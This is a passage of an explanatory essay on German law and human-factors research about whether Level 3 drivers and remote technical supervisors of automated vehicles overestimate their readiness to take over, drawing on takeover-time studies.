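# The illusion of readiness to perceive in automated driving, and whether distance from the vehicle makes it worse

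## What do people still do when a vehicle drives itself?

In automated driving, hardware and software do part or all of the driving for long stretches, including steering, braking, accelerating, and watching the road for anything that calls for a response. Almost all of it still involves people. Depending on the system, a person may watch from behind the wheel, read behind the wheel, or wait in a distant office for a vehicle to report a problem. Any of them may have to make sense of a traffic scene at short notice. How much of the scene can they take in, and do they overestimate how much?

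The second worry about the people in the office is that an illusion of being ready is worse for them than for a driver who has let the car take over, because they are not in the car. Dix, Helmert and colleagues (2021), who work at TU Dresden and the vehicle-testing organisation DEKRA, made this argument in *Autonom und unfallfrei*. Understanding it requires some terms, most of which come from one document.

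### Who notices, and who responds

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. The standard is better known by its number, J3016. Levels 2 to 5, which matter most here, differ mainly in who has to notice a problem and who has to respond when the system cannot continue driving.

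| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system cannot carry on | The person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, with partial help from the system | The driver, at once | Is driving |
| 3 | The system | The person in the driver's seat, on request | May look away but must answer the request |
| 4 | The system, within set limits of place, weather and so on | The system | Is a passenger |
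| 5 | The system, wherever an ordinary driver could cope | The system | Is a passenger |

A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but it detects only some of what happens on the road, and the driver has to detect the rest. It is easy to mistake for a car that drives itself. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on the website NewlyPossible, has a usable test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

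At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must still respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume driving (SAE International calls it a "request to intervene"). The system issues one when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for or when part of it fails, and it can then keep driving for at least several seconds while the driver gets ready. The driver either continues the trip or, if it cannot or should not go on, brings the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. Some Level 3 cars can stop by themselves in certain situations, such as when there is a free hard shoulder, but drivers cannot rely on this.

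A Level 4 car must reach the minimal risk condition without human help, so its occupant may be asleep. Near the end of a motorway, the car may chime to offer to hand back control, and if nobody responds, it stops safely. The chime is not a takeover request as the standard defines it, because safety does not depend on the response.

SAE International calls the state of a Level 3 driver "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring. A person can hear a fire alarm without having watched it. Similarly, a Level 3 driver must notice a takeover request, or a burst tyre pulling the car to the left, but need not have been following the traffic. Most problems with readiness arise because a driver can notice the request without knowing what is on the road.

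A level records what the manufacturer intends rather than anything measured. If a Level 3 driver falls asleep, the car is still a Level 3 car and the driver is still officially the person ready to take over. The level specifies the human's job, but we need other evidence to find out whether the human can do it.

A Level 5 system can drive on any road and in any weather that an ordinary driver could manage, and it stops by itself in worse conditions, such as a flood or a white-out, so it needs no supervisor to be safe. No system in service seems to fit this description. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement among researchers and practitioners that current systems cannot realistically handle every situation that drivers manage today. Any claim about the supervisors of Level 5 vehicles is therefore hypothetical.

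The literature sometimes blurs the line between Level 4 and Level 5 a bit. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) write that even Level 5 cars will sometimes need a human, for instance when a contractor directs traffic by hand at a construction site. But ordinary drivers follow hand signals all the time, so a car whose makers know it can't do this is Level 4. Dix and colleagues imagine a car that drives itself under all conditions, which is Level 5, yet needs a person's approval to get past some roadworks. They classify it as "Level 4 and above", and it makes sense to read that as Level 4.

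The terms for these levels also differ between English and German. The standard's names for Levels 3 and 4 are "conditional" and "high" driving automation, and much English writing therefore uses "highly automated" for Level 4, including vehicles with nobody at the wheel. In German usage, *hochautomatisiert* means roughly Level 3, a car whose driver must take over on request. If a German finding about "highly automated" driving is translated word for word, readers can mistake evidence about Level 3 drivers for evidence about users of Level 4 vehicles.

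### The people in and around the vehicle

The Level 3 driver is an on-board fallback driver, who may do something else until the takeover request comes. A safety driver looks the same from outside the vehicle, but companies put safety drivers in test vehicles to watch the road the whole time and step in before a software error causes a crash. Level 2 demands the same attention from a driver, but a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver on board still counts as Level 4 because the level is based on the intended product. Studies of safety drivers therefore apply only indirectly to people who may look away. A passenger has no part in operating the vehicle, even in the driver's seat.

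People outside the vehicle have two main roles, remote assistance and remote driving. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice when it gets stuck, but the vehicle still does the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle in real time.

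Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the person's input goes. If it goes into sensing or planning, it is assistance; if it goes to the controllers or directly to the steering and brakes, it is driving. A steering wheel on the operator's desk doesn't by itself show that the operator is driving, since the software could treat a turn of the wheel as a hint about how a human reads the scene. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, add that remote assistance has no real-time requirement. That is true of the vehicle, which can stand and wait, but the traffic around it keeps moving. They also write that a vehicle running at Level 4 drops to Level 1 or 2 while somebody drives it remotely.

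German law requires a technical supervisor for a driverless vehicle. Shi and colleagues interpret this role as that of a remote assistant, who can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle but generally need not watch it continuously. The vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and reject it if it would put somebody at risk. Germany has also permitted remote driving since December 2025, under a separate ordinance that runs for five years. "Remote supervisor" is the wider term for anyone outside an automated vehicle who monitors it, assists it or can stop it.

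The SAE International standard also allows for a remote fallback-ready user, a role that gets little attention. This person sits outside the vehicle but has the Level 3 job of answering a takeover request and then driving. Under the standard, at least, the duty to take over doesn't depend on how close the person is to the vehicle.

### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

Research on all these people relies on the concept of situation awareness. The most cited account comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who developed it with military pilots. She divided situation awareness into three levels, unrelated to the SAE levels: perceiving the elements of a scene, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next.

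Mutzenich and colleagues prefer "prediction" to "projection" for the last of these levels, because pilots can calculate from instruments while drivers mostly rely on experience. They also doubt that people work through the levels in order. They showed ten licensed drivers eight silent videos of road scenes online and asked after each what was happening and what would happen next. The drivers freely mixed the two in their answers. Ten people describing video clips is weak evidence about trained staff in a control room, but the caution seems right. Perceiving, understanding and projecting are a way to sort what somebody needs to know, and it would be a mistake to read them as a fixed sequence.

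Driving keeps people's situation awareness current. When the vehicle drives itself, they can end up "out of the loop", no longer involved in what it is doing from moment to moment. Dix and colleagues compare the occupants of a driverless car to taxi passengers, who probably pay little attention to the traffic and should not be expected to have situation awareness.

Level 3 drivers drop out of the loop when the system takes over and have to get back in. A technical supervisor who receives an alert may never have been in that vehicle's loop. Dix and colleagues stress that the supervisor meets a problem suddenly, as a passive observer with only some of the information, whereas a driver takes in the traffic continuously. Both need time to build awareness of the situation.

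### A closed lane and a solid line

Dix and colleagues build their argument around an invented scene, slightly adapted here. A driverless Level 4 car is taking a family to the airport. Roadworks block its lane, and the only way past is across a solid line into the oncoming lane. The car stops, and an alert appears in a control room: lane blocked, trip interrupted, solid line. The supervisor accepts the case and opens the camera views. The front camera shows a barrier and several cars ahead crossing the line to get round it. The rear camera shows a queue stretching out of sight. The screens don't show when the oncoming traffic will get its turn. The software proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor has to decide whether to allow it.

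In the original, the supervisor says yes because the gap to the car in front does not look very large. Dix and colleagues present this as a case with ideal conditions, since the car is already standing safely and the menu offers an option. Even so, the approval depends on a guess that the drivers ahead know what they are doing.

To do better than guess, the supervisor has to perceive the barrier and how far it runs, the line, the car's own position, the vehicles in front and behind, anyone on foot, and above all any oncoming traffic and its speed. They have to understand that the lane is closed, although ordinary stop-and-go traffic might look much the same on a screen, and whether the cars ahead are crossing because it is their turn or because they are taking a risk. They also have to project whether the oncoming lane will stay empty until the car is back on its own side, and whether an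 impatient driver in the queue will pull out in the meantime.

As a made-up example of that last step, suppose the closed stretch is 60 metres long and the car passes it at 15 km/h. The car spends about 14 seconds on the wrong side of the road, and in that time an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 200 metres. The supervisor therefore has to check that the road is clear for about 260 metres ahead of the car, using a camera stuck behind other vehicles.

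In a Level 3 car on the same road, the driver might be reading when the system reaches its limit and issues a takeover request, with the car still rolling towards the barrier. (This is partly a thought experiment, because SAE International's examples of Level 3 are mostly on freeways, which have no oncoming lane.) The driver has little time to perceive, understand and project the same things as the supervisor, and then steer through the gap or stop. They have a windscreen, mirrors, the noise of the traffic and the feel of the car slowing down to work with.

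The driver and the supervisor differ in more than their distance from the vehicle. The driver is in a moving car and has to carry out the manoeuvre, while the supervisor only approves a manoeuvre for a stationary vehicle, which then checks it again. The driver has also travelled down the road, even if they were reading at the time. If supervisors overrate their readiness more than drivers do, any of these differences could be the reason. A cleaner comparison would be between the Level 3 driver and the remote fallback-ready user, who gets the same takeover request at the same barrier and has to do the same driving from somewhere else.

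## Where does the phrase come from, and what does it claim?

"Readiness to perceive" began as a term in Germany's Road Traffic Act, and psychologists who doubted it later added the word "illusion". The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) is the act's official text, but its rules on automated driving date from 2017 and 2021.

### Looking away while staying ready

Section 1b, from the 2017 amendment, allows drivers to turn away from the traffic and the controls while an automated function is driving the car. They must still be *wahrnehmungsbereit*, ready to perceive, to such a degree that they can take over at any time. They must take over without delay if the system requests it, or if they recognise, or "must recognise because of obvious circumstances", that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer hold.

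The rule exists partly to protect drivers. In its review of the 2017 amendment, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), the German federal government explains that drivers needed to know when they could look away without risking a charge of negligence. Drivers who look away in a car with only assistance systems, such as a Level 2 car, still risk that charge. The government takes "without delay" to mean without culpable hesitation, and whether a driver has complied depends on the individual case.

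Section 1a requires the system to warn the driver with "sufficient" time in reserve, and section 1b requires the driver to be ready enough to do their duty, but neither gives a figure in seconds or a list of permitted activities. The definition is a bit circular, because a driver is ready if they could take over. Only the driver can judge that beforehand, and they are looking at something else. If drivers are bad at judging their own readiness, they can break the rule while believing that they are keeping it.

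The two triggers also differ in what the driver has to do. A driver who is reading can hear a chime, but to act on obvious circumstances they have to notice a problem without being alerted, even though they have a right to look away. If the car starts drifting over the lane markings and no request comes, a driver absorbed in a film might miss it, and a court could still decide that they should have noticed. A research report for DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers' association, found that other activities affect the safety of a takeover especially when drivers have to recognise the need for it without a request.

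The duty also applies above Level 3. Under section 1a, whoever activates the function and uses it to control the car remains its driver, even with their hands off the wheel. The original wording covered "highly or fully automated" functions, which the government equates with Levels 3 and 4. So the SAE International standard would allow a person using a Level 4 function in their own car to sleep, but German law still requires them to stay ready. The current text says only "automated". A bill before the Deutscher Bundestag justified this change as making the terms more consistent and separating them more clearly from autonomous driving.

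When the government reported on the new rules in April 2021, it knew of no manufacturer that had applied for German approval of a Level 3 or Level 4 car. The first international regulation for such a system had come into force that January and covered lane keeping on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The early argument about readiness was therefore about cars that nobody in Germany could buy, so researchers had no ordinary owners to observe.

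### From a vague term to an illusion

The German Road Safety Council (DVR) objected to the term within five months. Its *Automated Driving Functions* (2017), a resolution that its board passed on 8 November, called for replacing "readiness to perceive" with a technically informed description of the minimum requirements for using a vehicle at each degree of automation. The DVR also wanted definitions of "obvious circumstances" and intended use that drivers could fully understand.

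In the resolution, the DVR criticised the requirement as unclear but did not call readiness an illusion, and it expected automation to contribute significantly to road safety. This is a milder criticism, since people may well be able to meet a requirement that lawmakers have worded badly. The English version obscures the criticism by translating the term as "attentiveness", although the purpose of section 1b is to let drivers turn their attention elsewhere. A footnote in the DVR's *Psychologische Anforderungen an die Nutzung automatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (2022) confirms that the criticised term was *Wahrnehmungsbereitschaft*.

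By 2022 the DVR had come closer to a psychological objection, arguing that automation does not release people from permanent monitoring as long as they are legally drivers. A year earlier, the Bundesregierung had written that drivers do not need to monitor these systems. The disagreement is partly about wording, because the DVR explains that drivers must be able to take over when asked, which is much less than watching the road. But the DVR also holds that drivers must keep recognising obvious hazards and system limits, and that monitoring therefore becomes their main task.

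Somebody watching a film can't do that. If the DVR is right about the second trigger, section 1b removes much of the freedom it grants. The government's position makes more sense if "obvious" means obvious even to a person who isn't looking, as a violent jolt would be. The Act's wording allows either interpretation, so drivers have to guess which one applies.

Between the two resolutions, Müller, Reimann and Wagner (2018) published *Automatisiertes Fahren – Neue Anforderungen an die Kraftfahreignung?* ("Automated driving – new demands on fitness to drive?"). Dix and colleagues credit them with the point that, at Level 3, people control their actions less well when their mental representation, or working picture, of the vehicle, the road and the automation is wrong, too coarse or full of gaps. Thomas Wagner of DEKRA seems to have worked on both papers, so the later argument probably continues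 the earlier one.

Dix and colleagues make the claim about distance in a single sentence. They write that, compared with Level 3, the illusion of readiness to perceive gets worse (*verschärft sich*) in autonomous driving with a technical supervisor, because the supervisor is spatially separated from the driving task. They don't cite Müller and colleagues or anyone else for the word "illusion", and they write "the illusion" as if readers already knew about it.

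The argument leading up to that sentence goes roughly as follows. How well a person understands a driving task depends on what they perceive at the time, the feedback they get while acting, and their experience and expectations. A supervisor gets only some of the information and has to infer the rest, so their picture of the situation is more likely to contain errors and gaps. Such errors and gaps are already a problem for Level 3 drivers sitting in the car.

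This is a good argument that supervisors will understand less, but it doesn't establish an illusion, which would require them to have a false belief about how much they understand. The studies cited by Dix and colleagues concern misjudged speeds and distances, and delayed situation awareness. As Dix and colleagues describe them, none compares people's confidence with their performance. They later note that transmission delays can badly impair an operator's sense of control. This is some evidence against an illusion, because an operator who doesn't feel in control may also feel less ready.

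### What the Act asks of a technical supervisor

Dix and colleagues were discussing a bill and a ministry draft of the accompanying regulation. The supervisor's position under the rules now in force looks like this beside the driver's:

| | Driver using an automated function | Technical supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Do they have to watch continuously? | No, but they must stay ready to perceive | No, the vehicle must manage without permanent supervision |
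| What calls them to act? | A takeover request or obvious circumstances | Signals from the vehicle, or its stop in a minimal risk condition |
| What do they have to do? | Take over the driving | Assess and release manoeuvres, deactivate the autonomous function, evaluate status signals, and contact the occupants after a minimal risk stop |
| How fast? | Without delay | Without delay when deactivating the function or contacting occupants; a manoeuvre must wait until the data allow a judgement |
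| What if they don't respond? | Section 1a requires no automatic safe stop | The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself |

The Act contains most of what Dix and colleagues took from the bill. When the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first enter a minimal risk condition, then propose a manoeuvre and send data to help the supervisor judge it. It must also announce the need for a decision with "sufficient time in reserve", a phrase as vague here as it is for drivers.

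Some of the gaps they complained about also remain. Sections 1d to 1f don't limit how many vehicles one person may supervise or define the "system limits" at which a vehicle has to stop. The regulation followed in 2022. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, its section on the supervisor covers qualifications and delegating tasks to other staff. It also requires the supervisor to investigate and document why a vehicle made a minimal risk manoeuvre, and whether it had to, before the vehicle leaves the minimal risk state, so the supervisor may have to explain events they weren't watching.

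The word *wahrnehmungsbereit* does not appear in the sections on technical supervisors in the Bundesministerium der Justiz text. Dix and colleagues reasonably extend the term from drivers to supervisors, but the Act itself only lists supervisors' tasks and sets no standard for their readiness.

One of those tasks does depend on the supervisor's opinion of their own knowledge. They may release a manoeuvre only if the data from the vehicle allow them to judge the situation and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger road safety. So at the closed lane, the supervisor has to decide whether the camera views are good enough before deciding whether the road is clear. They have a legal reason to refuse if they know the view is poor, but a supervisor who overestimates how much they can see will accept a poor view too readily and may release the car with an oncoming vehicle just out of view.

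Overconfidence would therefore look different in the two jobs. The driver settles into a film wrongly believing that they could take over in time, while the supervisor wrongly believes, while looking at the scene, that they have seen enough. A fair comparison would have to ask both about their confidence at the same point, either before the alert or after it.

The technical supervisor may not steer the vehicle, because section 1e requires the vehicle to carry out alternative manoeuvres by itself. Dix and colleagues' story about the family going to the airport nevertheless ends with an employee in a virtual-reality headset steering the car through a later stretch of the roadworks. As they pointed out, the bill did not provide for remote driving. A separate ordinance, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Road Traffic Remote Driving Ordinance), has permitted it since December 2025. As its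 full title indicates, the ordinance grants exemptions from ordinary traffic rules.

Remote drivers are as separated from the vehicle as technical supervisors are, but they have to watch continuously while driving, as Shi and colleagues note. They don't have the right to turn away that section 1b grants. Research on them can show how distance affects a person's view of the road, but it is less informative about people who have to build an understanding of the situation from scratch when an alert arrives.

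### Whose illusion is it?

The phrase has two possible meanings, and Dix and colleagues don't say which they intend. It could mean that lawmakers assume a readiness that people don't have, in which case drivers may know how unready they are. It could also mean that drivers and supervisors overestimate their own readiness.

A driver might look up from her book, tell her passenger that she could never cope if the car asked her to take over now, and go back to reading. She isn't as ready as the Act requires, so the lawmakers are wrong about her, but she has no illusion about her own readiness.

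The article gives some support for both meanings. The sentence just before the claim is about faulty mental representations, which fits the second meaning. The sentences just after it call for lawmakers to define the supervisor's tasks and check that people can do them before the vehicles arrive, which fits the first.

Who is mistaken affects both the remedy and the evidence needed. If lawmakers are wrong, they can demand less of people or spell out minimum requirements, as the DVR proposed. If people misjudge themselves, a better definition will help only partly, since they may sincerely think they meet it. Researchers can check a lawmaker's assumption by measuring performance alone, but to detect overconfidence they also have to find out how ready people thought they were.

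Lower readiness at a distance doesn't automatically make the illusion worse under the first meaning either, because the Act also expects less of the supervisor, whose vehicle is generally standing still and can refuse a dangerous instruction. Showing that distance makes the illusion worse would require evidence that supervisors fall further short of lawmakers' expectations than drivers do.

### Felt minus actual readiness

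The second meaning is the more psychological one, and it is easy to write down. Let *A* be actual readiness, the share of the safety-relevant information that a person can take in and use in the time available. Let *F* be felt readiness, the share that they believe they can take in and use in the same time. The illusion of readiness is then

illusion = *F* − *A*, if this is greater than zero.

A person who underestimates themselves has no illusion of readiness, though they may have other problems, such as hesitating too long.

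The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are ten equally important things to know at the closed lane, such as whether a car is coming and whether the driver behind is pulling out. A Level 3 driver believes she can take in eight of them in time but manages only six. A remote supervisor can take in three. How many does he believe he can take in?

| Invented case | Felt readiness | Actual readiness | Illusion |
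|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 driver | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Overconfident remote supervisor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Well-calibrated remote supervisor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both versions of the supervisor are half as ready as the driver, but one has twice her illusion and the other has none, so lower readiness alone doesn't necessarily mean a larger illusion. With these numbers, the supervisor's illusion exceeds the driver's only if his felt readiness is above 0.5. More generally, when both people are overconfident, the illusion is larger at a distance only if distance reduces actual readiness more than it reduces felt readiness.

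It is quite possible that felt readiness would fall too. A driver behind a windscreen has few reminders of what she is missing, whereas a supervisor can see that his information is incomplete when an image freezes or a queue runs off the edge of the screen. But a wall of camera views might seem to show everything. We can't tell which effect is stronger by reasoning alone.

A small illusion does not guarantee safety. The well-calibrated supervisor knows only three of the ten things, and he is useful mainly because he will refuse to release the car until he knows more. Refusing takes time and annoys the people in the queue, but a Level 3 driver in a moving car may not have that option.

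The formula's scores are also difficult to compare between roles, because a driver who has to steer through the gap needs some information that a supervisor approving a manoeuvre doesn't. If one scores 0.6 and the other 0.3, those may be shares of different sets of information. To compare the two, researchers need to give them the same scene and the same decision, or at least score them only on the information that both jobs require.

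### Four claims in one sentence

Dix and colleagues' sentence bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Level 3 drivers are less ready to perceive than the law assumes.
2. They don't notice this, so they feel readier than they are.
3. Spatial separation makes a supervisor's actual readiness lower than that of a driver in the vehicle.
4. Spatial separation widens the gap between felt and actual readiness.

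The first claim is awkward to test because the Act gives no figure to compare drivers with. Researchers can measure how long people need to understand a scene, but they have to use a particular system or regulation to determine how much time is available. The answer also depends on who is driving. In its 2022 paper, the DVR insists that automated functions must be safe for everyone who is fit to drive, including older people whose mental abilities have declined without illness. Young, healthy volunteers could pass a test that many licence holders would fail.

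Testing the second claim requires a self-estimate and a performance score from the same person in the same situation. Slow takeovers don't establish it, because the drivers may have expected to be slow. A survey in which drivers say they feel confident doesn't establish it either, because some of them may be right.

Dix and colleagues' reasoning supports the third claim best, and testing it requires only measures of performance. But the test has to hold other factors constant, such as how long each person has been following the trip.

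The fourth claim is what "worse" means if the illusion is in people's heads. Testing it requires measuring both felt and actual readiness, for people inside the vehicle and for people outside it. The claim doesn't follow from the other three, and it could be true even if the third is false, since an impressive control room could raise felt readiness without changing actual readiness.

Some of the data for the third claim may come from ordinary operation. Section 1g of the Act requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store records whenever the technical supervisor intervenes or an accident nearly happens, including the network delay and the times at which the supervisor approved manoeuvres. The federal motor transport authority may pass data that don't identify anyone to universities for accident research. However, the thirteen items that must be recorded don't include what the supervisor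 believed they had seen.

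## How ready are Level 3 drivers to take in traffic?

The Road Traffic Act doesn't specify how many seconds drivers have to take over, but the international regulation for motorway lane-keeping systems does. Kusch and Frank (2023) explain in *Abschlussbericht zum Vorhaben „Aufgabeneinflüsse auf die Übernahme aus hochautomatisierter Fahrt“*, their report for the accident insurers' association DGUV, that drivers have ten seconds for an unplanned takeover, after which the car must reduce the risk by itself. The regulation's original speed limit of 60 km/h has since risen to 130 km/h. In ten seconds without braking, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

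This makes it easier to test the claim that Level 3 drivers are less ready than the law assumes. If somebody has been watching a film, how much of the traffic can they take in within ten seconds, and does that leave them time to act?

### From the signal to the steering wheel

A takeover request may be a sound, a light, a vibration or a mix of these. The driver has to stop any other activity, look at the road, take hold of the wheel, work out what is happening, decide what to do, and then steer or brake. These steps overlap, and people do them in different orders.

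In a driving simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers on average looked up from their other activity after half a second, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and scanned the mirrors after about three seconds (reported in Lu's 2020 Delft dissertation, *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*). Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf found that drivers looked at the road and took the wheel "almost reflexively", but that a distracting task still impaired how they processed the traffic.

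Drivers can put their hands back on the wheel before they understand the traffic, because the wheel is always in the same place and the signal alone is enough to start the movement. To understand the traffic, they have to look in several places in turn and compare what they see with what they saw a moment earlier. One glance in a mirror might show a car 60 metres behind in the left lane, but not whether it is catching up.

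In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, rather than to when the driver's hands are on the wheel. Researchers usually define that input as a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. Liang, Calvert and van Lint note that the time people need to get physically ready hardly changes from one traffic situation to another, as we would expect if it depended mostly on the signal.

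Conscious input is still an imperfect sign of understanding, since a driver can brake hard without knowing what is behind them. In a preprint of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) use the term "rush control" for a hurried response by someone who ran out of time to finish working out the situation.

### How long does it take to read a road?

In an experiment published in 2017, Lu and two colleagues tried to measure that hidden part of the takeover. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's viewpoint, with mirrors in the picture and four or six other cars around. Each person saw 24 clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants recreated its final moment by placing cars on an overhead view of the road and marking each as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own.

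People learned different things at different speeds. After three seconds, they were about as good as they would get at placing cars in the right lanes. Their errors in the number of cars levelled off at about seven seconds, and their errors in position at about 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. (Levelling off means that more time made no clear difference, not that people got everything right.)

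Together with the simulator times, this gives a rough sequence:

| What the person has done or knows | Time |
|---|---|
| Looked up from the other activity | 0.5 seconds after the request |
| Put their hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds after the request |
| Scanned the mirrors | About 3 seconds after the request |
| Which lanes the other cars are in | About 3 seconds of watching |
| How many cars there are | About 7 seconds of watching |
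| Where the cars are | About 12 seconds of watching |
| Which cars are faster or slower | Still improving at 20 seconds of watching |

So a driver who only watched for the full ten seconds would know roughly how many cars there were, but would still be unsure of some positions and many speeds, and would have no time left to act. The eye-tracking data fit this order of number, then position, then speed. Early in a clip, people looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors, and later they looked more at the road. Lu suggests that they first found the cars and then followed them individually.

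Dix and colleagues give five to eight seconds for perceiving a scene and more than 20 seconds for understanding it. These figures seem to come from this experiment, but five to eight seconds isn't among its results, where participants took seven to 12 seconds to perceive the basic layout. The 20-second figure is about right for judging relative speed, but that is only one part of understanding, and participants didn't have to explain which cars mattered or what would happen next.

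The 20-second figure probably also depends on the clips. The other cars were at most 9 km/h (2.5 metres per second) faster or slower than the viewer's own, a difference that is hard to see at a distance. On a real motorway, a car approaching much faster would be easier to notice but would also leave less time.

Other features of the experiment made the task easier than a real takeover. The participants were aged 20 to 31 and came from an engineering university, whose students tend to have good spatial skills. They weren't sleepy or busy with something else beforehand, and none of the cars braked or changed lanes. But the small screen made the task harder, as did losing marks for misplacing a distant car that a driver could safely have ignored. The results are a decent guide to the order in which people pick up information, but they don't show how many seconds a particular driver needs.

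In the experiment, people who said they had too little time didn't reliably do worse at rebuilding the scene, which is a first hint that people may not be good at judging their own readiness.

### From knowing to deciding

A driver may not need to know where every car is to make the right choice. Lu and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which 32 people also had to choose whether to swerve left, swerve right, only brake, or leave the automation in control. Some clips added a hazard. The car in front braked to a standstill, and by the end of the clip it was about 20 metres away while the viewer's car was still doing 100 km/h. Impact was less than a second away, so braking could no longer prevent a crash. When other cars blocked both sides, the correct choice was to only brake.

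After watching for nine seconds, people chose correctly in 75% of the hazardous situations. They had up to five more seconds to select an answer, and they didn't have to carry it out. A real driver would have to decide while the car was moving and then steer accurately, so a one-in-four error rate is worrying. But the test was harsh, because a sensible Level 3 driver would not usually spend several seconds watching a car ahead stop without doing anything.

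A frequent mistake was braking when nothing was wrong, especially after short clips. This is an understandable precaution, but it may surprise the driver behind.

The hazard hardly affected how well people rebuilt the rest of the scene, except in the one-second clips, where they made larger errors in position. The stopped car probably held their attention and kept them from looking in the rear-view mirror. How well people rebuilt scenes correlated only weakly to moderately with how well they decided what to do. This matters for measuring actual readiness, which depends only on safety-relevant information. A person may miscount the cars and still notice the gap they need, or may count correctly but choose the wrong side.

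Other evidence suggests that ten seconds can be enough to detect a single important hazard. In a simulator study that Lu describes, Samuel and colleagues gave drivers four to 12 seconds before they reached a place where a pedestrian might be hidden. The drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect the danger as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Steadying the car can take longer, and other simulator studies suggest that control may not fully settle until 20 or even 40 seconds after the driver takes over.

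### What takeover times leave out

Drivers may take over before they are ready. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which the average takeover took 2.72 seconds, which by itself makes ten seconds look generous. But by 2.72 seconds, the people watching Lu's clips had only just worked out which lane each car was in.

The same meta-analysis also found that drivers generally take over more slowly, but better, when the car gives them more time. A fast takeover may therefore be a sign of time pressure. If a manufacturer shortened the warning, its drivers might seem to improve because they took over faster.

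Takeover times also vary widely around the average. Mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, and several research teams, including Eriksson and Stanton, have found that a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. In a hypothetical group where nine drivers take two seconds each and the tenth takes 12, the average of three seconds is well within the limit, even though the tenth driver has missed it.

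Some of the variation comes from traffic density. In one simulator experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in either case. Older drivers were no slower in that experiment, but in another, where participants had been reading, they took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61. It is therefore unclear how much age matters, which is a problem because the DVR demands that these functions be safe for everyone who is fit to drive.

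Whether drivers are holding something matters more than whether they are talking. According to Kusch and Frank, the meta-analysis found that using a hand-held device added 1.33 seconds on average, while visual tasks that left the hands free added 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. The lane-keeping regulation addresses this by permitting other activities only on the car's own displays, which switch off when the driver has to take over, whereas a book would still be in the driver's hands.

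Records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers give an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. But the people in those cars were probably safety drivers, who would already have been watching the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly someone who has been looking away can take over.

Liang and colleagues conclude that takeover results improve as drivers get more time than they need, but worsen again if the request comes far too early, partly because drivers may treat it as a false alarm. They suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. This is a reasonable idea, but they describe the relationship only qualitatively, so a manufacturer can't use it to work out how many seconds to add.

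### When no request comes

All these times start with a request, but the "obvious circumstances" in section 1b may arise without one.

In the DGUV report, Kusch and Frank describe a test-track experiment that researchers from TU Dresden ran with DEKRA's technology centre and the company FSD. Nineteen people planned delivery routes on a screen while the car drove itself, and 18 others had no such task. When a sound gave them ten seconds' notice in a non-critical situation, drivers in both groups took back control in time.

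The results were very different without a warning. Drivers did worst when they could recognise the problem only by seeing a gradual change, such as a car slowly drifting out of its lane. In those cases, the route planning raised the risk of taking over too late by 150%, mainly because some drivers didn't notice that anything was wrong and so didn't react at all.

An increase of 150% means the risk was two and a half times as high. For example, if two in ten undistracted drivers had been late, five in ten route planners would have been. Kusch and Frank don't give the underlying rates, and with fewer than 20 people in each group, the true increase could be quite a bit smaller or larger. But an increase is plausible, and the law exposes drivers to this situation.

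The experiment may also explain where the word "illusion" comes from. Kusch presented the work at a conference in Chemnitz in 2021 under the title *Die Illusion der Wahrnehmungsbereitschaft* ("The illusion of readiness to perceive"), with colleagues including Helmert, Wagner and Pannasch, who wrote the article about technical supervisors with Dix. This would explain why Dix and colleagues didn't introduce the term. As Kusch and Frank describe the experiment, though, the researchers recorded whether and how fast people took over and how strained they felt, but not how ready people had believed they were. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's actual readiness was low, but it doesn't show that they overestimated it, as the word "illusion" implies.

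The report's main experiment, in a moving simulator, tested only takeovers that followed a request. The 69 participants, whose average age was 26, each completed three drives of about 40 minutes. They imagined working for a catering company, and on two of the drives they planned delivery routes for a cash bonus. After 28 or 35 minutes, fog, roadworks or a dirty road surface triggered a request, and participants had eight seconds to respond, with a vehicle or roadworks sign blocking the lane ahead.

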